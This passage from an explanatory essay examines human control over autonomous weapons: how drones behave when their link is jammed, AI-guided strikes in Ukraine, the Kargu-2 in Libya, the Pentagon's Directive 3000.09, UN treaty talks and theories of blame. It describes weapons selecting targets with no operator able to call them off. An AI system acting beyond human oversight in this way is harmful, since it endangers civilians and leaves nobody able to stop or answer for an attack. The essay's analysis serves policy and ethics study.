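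| Self-destruct | Fragments may hit people below | Yes |
| Land | It leaves explosives where a child or the enemy may find them | Yes |
| Continue | It may kill people whom the operator would have spared | No |

The last column largely explains why armies choose to continue. Suppose the link fails after the lock in 600 of 1,000 attacks, and an operator with a working link would call off 3% of attacks. If the drones continue, 18 attacks go ahead that the operator would have stopped. If they do anything else, the army avoids those 18 but also loses 582 attacks that it wanted. These numbers are invented, but the ratio will usually look attractive to a commander, who suffers from the lost attacks and not from the mistaken ones.

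A drone's response to a lost link can depend on how far the attack has progressed. It might return if it loses contact during the search, and continue only if a person has already confirmed the target. US rules on lost communications make the same distinction. Designers could also let it continue for at most five seconds, or only in an area where the commander expects no civilians. Either limit would give up some of the 582 attacks to prevent some of the 18.

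Loitering is often the best choice at first, since the drone may fly out of the jammer's range. The drone still needs a second rule for when its battery runs low. Some fuzes can then destroy the munition or permanently disable themselves. Disabling the fuze makes a crash or landing safer but leaves the explosive in the wreck.

A munition built for a one-way flight may not have enough energy left to return, and jamming often disrupts satellite navigation as well as the link. Long-range Ukrainian drones can find their position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, according to a ministry account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly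 troops or civilians.

### Keeping the link with a cable

A fibre-optic cable avoids the choice unless the cable breaks. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies, much as the PackBot could trail a cable when jammers blocked its radio. Video and commands travel through the fibre, so neither radio jamming nor hills can block them. The signal takes about 0.1 milliseconds to cover 20 kilometres. Russia and Ukraine have used such drones in large numbers since 2024.

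Fibre is the best link available for calling off an attack. It gives the operator a clear picture almost until impact, including over the last 100 metres, when details become visible. In the example above, it would restore most of the 13 lost seconds.

Ten kilometres of fibre and its spool can weigh more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for the battery or the warhead. The fibre can also snag on a tree or break in a sharp turn. An abort may require such a turn, so a drone could lose its link by carrying out the command. Designers must therefore still choose what the drone does when the link fails. Enemy soldiers can sometimes follow the fibre back to the pilot. It also connects each drone to only one pilot and limits the drone's range, so it can't replace terminal guidance on drones that fly 200 kilometres.

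### How common these drones are, and how often they hit

Drones cause most of the damage in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, puts their share of battlefield strikes at 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but that includes drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target.

CSIS reports that in 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By November 2025, according to Pavlov and Hunder, Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems, some of them on thousands of drones. Trench Art, a newsletter, dates large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026.

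The claims for 2026 are much larger, but outsiders can hardly check them. Ukraine's defence ministry says that the number of AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. One unnamed defence source told Janes (2026) that in three months Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, American-made munitions with a range of over 200 kilometres, and that most of their strikes used AI guidance. McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that reliable numbers don't exist and that reports suggest a small share of all drones use AI guidance. These statements can all be true, because even ten times the 2024 share would be only 5%.

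The best-known accuracy figure comes from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since an attacker needs on average about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate and about 1.3 at 75%. But the study isn't a controlled test, and CSIS's interviewees included makers of guidance systems. CSIS also says that precision is "not very high" and that the army expects a hit within a reasonable radius rather than on an exact spot.

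Pilot skill and signal conditions may explain part of the gain. A novice in heavy jamming should benefit far more than an expert with a clear signal. A Forbes headline quoted by Euromaidan Press pairs a claimed 80% hit rate with the statement that human pilots "remain superior". The ministry has run large trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres and find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. Publishing the drones' hit rates alongside those of human pilots on the same course would help settle the question.

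Even a reliable hit rate would measure only how often drones reached their targets. For people on the ground, it matters just as much how often the target was wrong and how often an operator tried to abort a strike and couldn't. Neither army publishes such figures.

### Armed robots on the ground

Ground robots have not become as autonomous. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Some of the robots had machine guns, and others cleared mines. The surviving robots returned behind Ukrainian lines. CSIS calls the attack the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered the robots remotely, as they did with SWORDS in Iraq.

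Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots", but CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly explored autonomous navigation on the ground. Mud, ditches and rubble make it harder to navigate there than in the air. Ground robots have one advantage over flying drones when the link fails, which is that they can stop without crashing, but a stationary robot is an easy target.

### Drones with no link to lose

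With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, but a few drones may choose their own. McAuliffe describes the V2U, which Russia first used in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer with AI software in the wreckage. Versions from late 2025 had no communications equipment, so nobody can stop those after launch except by shooting them down. McAuliffe also reports that, according to Fedorov, a Ukrainian drone selected targets without contact with a pilot during strikes in Crimea, although Ukraine hasn't mass-produced it.

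On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreck believe AI chose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times. McAuliffe says operators picked the general area and the software picked the point to strike.

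This account is plausible, but it comes from one side in the war. Investigators can tell from a wreck that the software was able to choose a target, but they would probably need stored data from the drone's computer to prove that it did so on a particular flight. If the account is right, a wave-off might have saved the three people, but only if someone had been watching with a working link.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

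A similar dispute began with a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). It describes an offensive that started in March 2020, in which forces allied with Libya's UN-backed government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. According to the panel, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down the troops and their convoys. The panel adds that the autonomous weapons were programmed so they could attack without a data link to the operator, which it calls "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

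The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that weighs 7 kg and can fly for 30 minutes. The panel describes what the weapons could do but doesn't say which mode anyone used. Its use of the word "or" also leaves it unclear which weapon hit whom, and rocket launchers and heavy guns were firing in the same offensive. Many news outlets concluded that the Kargu-2 was the first drone to have hunted people by itself, but the panel doesn't claim that.

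It isn't clear that a Kargu-2 hurt anyone. The panel mentions "significant casualties", but in context the phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The panel describes jamming by the side that had the Kargu-2. The drone's operators therefore had less reason than Ukrainian pilots to expect a broken link, although jammers can disrupt friendly radios too.

Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the maker, STM, denied the drone could attack autonomously. STM's chief executive said the Kargu-2 can't select a target and attack unless an operator pushes the button. But Bode and Watts found that STM had previously advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and dropped this language after the UN report. They think STM changed its advertising without changing the drone.

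A claim STM made in a 2018 video may explain part of the disagreement. The company said the drone could "fire-and-forget" once somebody had entered the target's coordinates. A drone used this way needs no link during the attack, but a person has still chosen where it strikes. That would match the panel's "fire" and "forget" but not its "find", which implies that the drone searches for its own target.

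The panel's list of weapons transferred to the same side also includes a Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020. The Harpy received far less attention, although IAI advertises it as fully autonomous.

Video of the attacks probably wouldn't settle what happened. As Kallenborn says in the article that Rešlová reprints, a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in either mode. The best evidence would be the drone's settings and flight log, or testimony from whoever launched it.

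## The Pentagon's directive and the treaty talks: human control as a written requirement

The US military has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. It allows weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, although senior officials must first approve those that fall outside certain exceptions. It does not require a human in the loop, meaning someone who approves each attack, though many people believe it does. Because the European Union's civilian rules exclude weapons, policies like this one are the main written rules on how people should control an armed robot. Countries have discussed international rules for more than ten years, and in November 2026 they again put off deciding whether those rules should be binding.

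### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the second version of the directive, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator can override it.

A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as one column of enemy tanks. A munition sent to find any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous, because the operator has selected only a general class of target.

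The table applies the definitions to weapons from the earlier sections, as if the US military wanted to introduce them today. The classifications follow from the text and are not Pentagon rulings.

| Weapon | Classification under the 2023 text | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that a pilot steers by cable until impact | Manually guided munition, outside the directive | No |
| Drone with terminal guidance that attacks the vehicle its pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
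| Patriot in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it defends a base with personnel against sudden or massed attacks |
| Harpy searching for enemy radars | Autonomous | Yes |
| V2U with no communications equipment, if it picks its own target | Autonomous | Yes |

The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target only after launch. The crew must use tactics that maximise the chance that the missile's seeker, its target sensor, finds only the selected target when it switches on. Suppose the seeker covers a circle one kilometre across, an area of about 0.785 square kilometres. If civilian ships are scattered at random and the circle contains k of them on average, the chance of at least one being in view is

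1 − e⁻ᵏ.

On the open sea, with one civilian ship per 50 square kilometres, k is 0.016 and the chance is 1.6%. Near a port with one ship per two square kilometres, k is 0.39 and the chance is 32%. The directive sets no maximum, so the missile might count as semi-autonomous in both places, although the crew has much less control over what it hits near the port.

Some Ukrainian software shifts a pilot's rough mark onto a nearby vehicle, which makes the distinction even less clear. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update and that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

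### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows

The directive's central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't appear in the directive.

The central rule does not specify when people must exercise their judgment. Officials reviewing a design check that it allows for judgment in the "envisioned planning and employment processes", so a commander who chooses the search area and launch time may satisfy the rule without seeing the target. The people who launch a Harpy make these choices up to nine hours before it strikes.

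The directive also doesn't define "appropriate". Its defenders can argue that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a Patriot battery under mass attack can't wait for a person to approve every shot. It is also reasonable to leave more decisions to a computer that defends a ship on an empty sea than to one that attacks vehicles in a town.

But it's hard to prove that a design has failed to meet the requirement when the directive defines no threshold for meeting it. One reviewer might accept a loitering munition that needs a human decision only at launch, while another might insist that the same munition have a video link until impact. Both could claim to have applied the directive correctly.

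### Which clauses require an off-switch

The directive most clearly requires an off-switch in its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Operators must be able to "intervene and terminate engagements", even after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Similarly, an emergency stop on a factory robot must work even when the planning software has frozen.

The directive counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, which makes the requirement stricter than it looks. Read literally, it means operators must be able to stop the weapon even while an enemy is jamming its radio. A crew can do that with a gun wired to the ship's control room, but a drone that receives its abort command by radio can meet the requirement only if it breaks off the attack by itself when the signal fails.

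However, this is only a definition. A weapon that doesn't meet it can't use the exemptions for supervised defensive weapons. But the reviewers can still approve it for service, so the US military could field an autonomous weapon that nobody can call back.

Under the 2023 directive, the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI also apply to weapons. One of them requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". That could mean aborting a drone's dive or grounding every drone of that type a week later. The principle covers only AI, so it may not apply to an older munition that simply homes in on radar signals.

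The directive's rules on interfaces require feedback on what the system is doing and "clear procedures" for switching functions on and off, though a procedure for switching off a munition needn't work after launch. The 2023 version adds, as an example, that the interface should clearly indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Such an indication might have helped the Patriot command centre in 2003, where an order to bring launchers to "ready" also let the computer fire.

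| Provision in the 2023 directive | Weapons it covers | Must a person be able to stop an attack under way? |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | No, judgment before launch may be enough |
| Limits on time and area | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | No, the weapon may end the attack by itself |
| Clear procedures for deactivation | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | Not necessarily after launch |
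| Ability to deactivate AI that misbehaves | Those that use AI | Perhaps, but with no time limit |
| Definition of operator supervision | Those that use the exemptions for supervised defence | Yes, even after a failure |

None of these provisions specifies a response time, a maximum failure rate or a separate stop circuit, so an engineer couldn't build a stop control from them alone. The directive leaves such details to the military's general standard for system safety, which it requires designers to follow, and to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

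The Department of Defense also says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, rather than "never engaging targets".

### Limits on time and place

Another clause requires the weapon to complete an attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it has to end the attack or get further input from the operator. The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), mentioned only time. The 2023 version added the area and other operational limits.

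Suppose a commander allows a munition to attack for 30 minutes within a square two kilometres wide. If the final dive takes 20 seconds, the munition has to ignore any target it finds in the last 20 seconds. If jamming of satellite navigation then makes its position uncertain by up to 200 metres, it can safely attack only targets that appear at least 200 metres from every edge. That leaves

1.6 km × 1.6 km = 2.56 km²,

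or 64% of the original area. Once the uncertainty reaches a kilometre, no permitted area remains, and the munition has to break off or ask its operator.

This clause limits where the weapon may strike as well as where it may travel, while a vacuum's no-go zone limits only travel. The clause also works without a radio link. If the link is down, the weapon can't get human input, so its only option is to end the attack.

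But losing the link doesn't by itself trigger the clause. The drone in the earlier example lost contact 13 seconds before impact. It would still hit the right vehicle within the permitted time and area, so it could continue, even if somebody had just walked up to the vehicle. The directive also doesn't specify what a munition should do after it ends an attack, such as circle, land or destroy itself.

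### The lost-link rule that disappeared

If communications failed or deteriorated, the 2012 version explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from attacking any target that an authorised person hadn't already selected. An armed drone could finish attacking the tank its operator had marked, but it couldn't look for another.

The 2023 version no longer contains this rule, though the change may matter less than it seems. A drone designed to choose its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it normally needs the same senior review that breaking the 2012 rule triggered. But the old rule was easy to test, since testers could cut the link and see whether the drone attacked anything new.

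The 2023 version also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Because nobody is on board, the supervisor depends entirely on a remote link, which an enemy can jam. If the link fails and a robot boat's gun keeps firing, the gun no longer seems to fit the definition of a supervised weapon.

### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt needs approval from three officials before formal development: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

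The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before the weapon enters service, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those the officials approved.

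Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the review. Supervised weapons don't need it either if they defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The last exemption is for weapons that affect equipment without lethal or physical force, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only "materiel" (equipment) targets. The 2012 version set the same limit by excluding humans as targets. Neither version bans autonomous weapons that target people, but such weapons normally need senior approval. An aircraft counts as equipment even with people aboard, so this limit offers little protection to the crew of a jet that the computer misidentifies as a missile.

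The review can block a weapon's design but not an individual attack. It can force a manufacturer to test a munition properly, but the reviewing officials can't know that a bus will later park next to the radar the munition is attacking.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version drops that exclusion, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to have each weapon's legality reviewed.

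### The revision ordered in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and the national-security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). His memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. A revision could remove the requirement for a working off-switch by changing only the definition of operator supervision.

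The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use far more of these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. According to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the command should reach its first stage of readiness by 1 October 2027. The deadlines Vincent lists cover matters such as choosing a commander, creating careers in robotics and obtaining purchasing powers, but not how operators should control the weapons.

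A dispute with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 also showed that the Pentagon doesn't rule out fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, for which it argued the models weren't reliable enough. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

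### What the UN draft says about deactivation

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draft elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), without deciding whether the agreement would be binding.

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon counts even if a person set its target parameters in advance, so the Harpy would qualify. The draft would prohibit using a weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures for achieving it.

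Under one of these measures, countries should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct, self-deactivation" or similar mechanisms. Because of the "and/or", a munition that destroys itself when its battery runs low would meet this measure even if nobody could call off its attack. Allowing either makes sense where jamming is likely, since a self-destruct timer doesn't need a radio link. But if a civilian appears before the timer runs out, the timer won't stop the attack.

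Other measures limit harm in advance. Countries should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and a weapon shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly by itself, for example through learning. A cap on attacks is useful even if nobody is supervising the weapon. If 2% of its attacks hit the wrong target, it will make an average of 0.1 such mistakes in five attacks and two in 100 attacks.

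During the talks, countries also discussed stronger wording, under which people would remain able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, one delegation objected that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The objection is convincing for a single interception, but a crew that can't abort the first missile may still have time to prevent a second launch. A treaty could also make an exception for air defence, as the US directive does.

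The stronger wording would have been closest to ISO's rule that an emergency stop must always be available. The weaker clause, on the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon, was still in the chair's paper during the group's final week in September 2026, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged countries to keep it.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a later preparatory meeting, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, calls the result "monumental" and says it specifies how people are to exercise control and judgment. Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations brought last-minute changes and important paragraphs were lost. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also finds that the report doesn't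 fully reflect the progress made, but considers it good enough to start negotiations. The organisation doesn't list the deactivation clause among the cuts, so the clause probably survived in some form.

### The case for and against a treaty

More than 70 countries support using the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria, one of the leading supporters of a treaty, argues that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. The US directive illustrates the risk because it is an internal policy. The Pentagon can rewrite it within months, and one official can waive the review it requires. Countries can leave a treaty too, but other members would usually notice and object.

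Russia and the United States say existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that each country should decide how to control its own. It also claimed that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm in war. This is the opponents' best argument, because a munition that recognises a tank may kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage. If so, a rule that made such weapons easy to jam could lead to more civilian deaths. Testing the claim would require figures on mistaken strikes, which neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes.

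Existing law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. But it mostly governs how armies choose and use weapons, and contains no specific rule that a munition must be able to receive an abort command. If a munition has no receiver, a commander can't call it off to spare a passing bus.

Turkey's position is similar to Russia's. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegation said that "control and human judgment" shouldn't mean constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding agreement.

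The International Committee of the Red Cross's main objection to autonomous weapons is that the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when. The Red Cross therefore wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The objection is strongest for a munition that searches a wide area for hours, where an off-switch helps only if somebody is watching. It is much weaker for a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open water.

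Human Rights Watch wants a lack of human control to be enough to make a weapon illegal. Its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) points out that the draft directs countries to ensure control but doesn't clearly prohibit weapons that lack it. This matters because the list of control measures uses the word "should", so a country could buy a munition with no way to deactivate it and argue that it had merely not followed a recommendation. A ban would close that gap, but countries would first have to agree on how much control is enough, which philosophers also dispute.

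### What the November conference decided

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules for these weapons. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

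The convention takes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement. During the last night, the supporters kept weakening the text to win over Russia and the United States. Løvold reports that at about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

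Løvold, writing in the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. The advocacy groups AP quotes blame Russia for most of the obstruction at the conference, although AP says both countries want fewer limits on developing such weapons.

The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both views are fair. The members have agreed for the first time to develop an instrument, but Russia or the United States can still block a binding one in 2028.

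Countries that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere. In October, 163 countries backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, and the General Assembly can decide by majority vote. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines left the convention's consensus process and agreed on a treaty in 1997, but Russia and the United States never joined. An autonomous weapons treaty without them could require members to build in an off-switch, but it wouldn't bind two of the countries developing these weapons fastest.

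## Who is responsible when a switch exists but cannot be used

Diplomats argue about human control partly because it affects who answers for a wrongful attack. Operators seem to be to blame if they could have stopped a weapon and didn't. It is harder to blame the Patriot crew that killed two British airmen, who had about a minute to act and were relying on a misleading symbol, or a drone pilot who can do nothing because the link fails 13 seconds before impact. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can fairly be blamed in such cases.

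### Sparrow's argument that nobody is to blame

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) contains the best-known argument. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has detected that they want to surrender, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge.

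Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. If nobody can, he argues, an army treats its enemies like vermin, families never learn who killed their relatives and why, and courts have nobody to prosecute. He then considers three candidates for who could be responsible.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. They may not be if they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, or if the weapon learned to do something they couldn't predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

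The commander looks like a better candidate for responsibility, because an artillery officer answers for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons, but argues that a weapon that really chooses its own targets is more than an inaccurate gun, and that punishing the commander for its choice would be unfair.

The machine itself can't be punished unless it can suffer in a way that would move people to sympathy. If it could suffer that way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

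Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too young to bear responsibility for their decisions and whose commanders don't fully control those decisions. Other philosophers call the result a "responsibility gap".

A law could make the reckless release of an autonomous weapon a crime in itself, as the use of child soldiers already is. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them in combat. The court didn't have to decide who was to blame for each shot the children fired, because putting them into battle was itself the crime.

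A commander can also foresee mistakes without knowing which attack will go wrong. If he launches 100 munitions and each has a 2% chance of hitting the wrong target, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The person who released the machine can't claim afterwards that its mistake took him by surprise. Sparrow would answer that this covers errors but not a deliberate choice by the machine. His argument depends on whether a machine can choose in a sense that relieves that person of responsibility. No weapon described so far clearly does. The paper *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and concludes that autonomous weapons aren't wrong in principle.

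Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Consent makes it fairer to punish that person, and a general who had accepted responsibility would have a strong reason to insist on a working abort command. But a general responsible for thousands of drones can't supervise each one, so the arrangement may ensure that someone can be blamed without preventing any deaths.

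Later versions of Russia's V2U drone had no communications equipment, so if the software chose where to strike in Zaporizhzhia, no operator could have called it off. But somebody decided to launch a drone with no receiver towards a city, and it seems fair to blame that person. In Libya, outsiders don't even know who launched the Kargu-2 or in which mode it flew. Flight logs recording who approved an attack and when the link failed would fill that kind of gap better than a philosophical theory could.

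### The operator as crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a different injustice, in which people blame whoever was closest to the machine. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The angle eventually became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

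The pilots had the means to save the aircraft, and doing so would have been fairly easy for part of the four minutes before the crash. But the feedback they received made the correct action look like a mistake. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

Another case is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misidentified her, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Some of the blame is fair, because she had a brake pedal and might have prevented the death. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the people who had left the car dependent on the driver's attention faced no charges either.

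The Patriot crews appear to have avoided the same treatment, though they seem likely candidates for it because they had little real control and the deaths made headlines. Investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody was charged or disciplined. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes a military spokeswoman saying that "no disciplinary action was warranted" for the other shooting either.

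The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) emphasised the crew's "split-second decision", while MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) attributed the deaths to the Patriot systems and named Raytheon as their maker. According to The Register, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin said that "no single cause was to blame".

Elish doesn't claim that every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. The Patriot crews may have escaped blame for another reason. They had followed the Army's own procedures, so punishing them would have cast doubt on those procedures.

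But there is no public record of anyone else being punished for the three deaths. This resembles Sparrow's responsibility gap, although it arose because many people each contributed a little rather than because the machine was too autonomous. The technology's reputation also survived without a scapegoat. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" despite the shootings.

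### Two conditions for meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define the kind of control that would make blame fair. They propose that a system must meet two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so its behaviour would change if those reasons or the relevant facts changed. An example of a system that fails at this is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that usually hits soldiers can have the same fault if it would still fire when there were children at the target.

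Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for it. The person needn't be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still responsible, because he chose to drink before driving.

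At least one person must have all of this understanding to meet the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody does, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

Neither condition refers to a button. The table applies both to machines from the earlier sections. Its verdicts are judgment calls, and the Harpy cases are hypothetical.

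| Case | Could someone stop it? | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy sent against a radar on an uninhabited island by an officer who knows its limits | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same Harpy sent by the same officer against a radar in a town | No | No, it can't detect civilians | Yes |
| Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado | Yes, for about a minute | No | Probably not |
| Warehouse carrier with a well-set scanner and trained staff | Yes | Yes, for people in its path | Yes |

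The officer has good reason to attack anything the Harpy might hit on the island, so it will act as he intends even without an abort command. The Patriot crew had a veto, but the computer was responding to a flight path that resembled a missile's, much as the photo program responded to snow. The crew don't seem to have known how broad the computer's classification rules were. Hawley had foreseen such problems, but he did not command a battery.

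The tracing verdict could also be the opposite, because exercises before the war had arguably put senior commanders in a position to know. Who is responsible will often depend on whether someone who could have found out counts as understanding the system, and the theory doesn't settle how hard that person should have looked.

Van den Hoven argues that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg couldn't easily make this check because nobody on duty knew that the ship's identification equipment had failed.

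Meeting the two conditions for meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack and the weapon does what he wants, the attack is under meaningful human control. A court would be right to treat it that way when deciding who is responsible, but that doesn't help the victims.

Tracking is also hard to maintain after launch. If a fishing boat shelters at the island while the Harpy is on its way, the officer's reasons change but the munition can't respond to them. The longer a weapon searches, the more such changes can occur. Meaningful control doesn't require a button, but a button is often the simplest way to keep control when the situation changes.

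### Arkin's case for the machine

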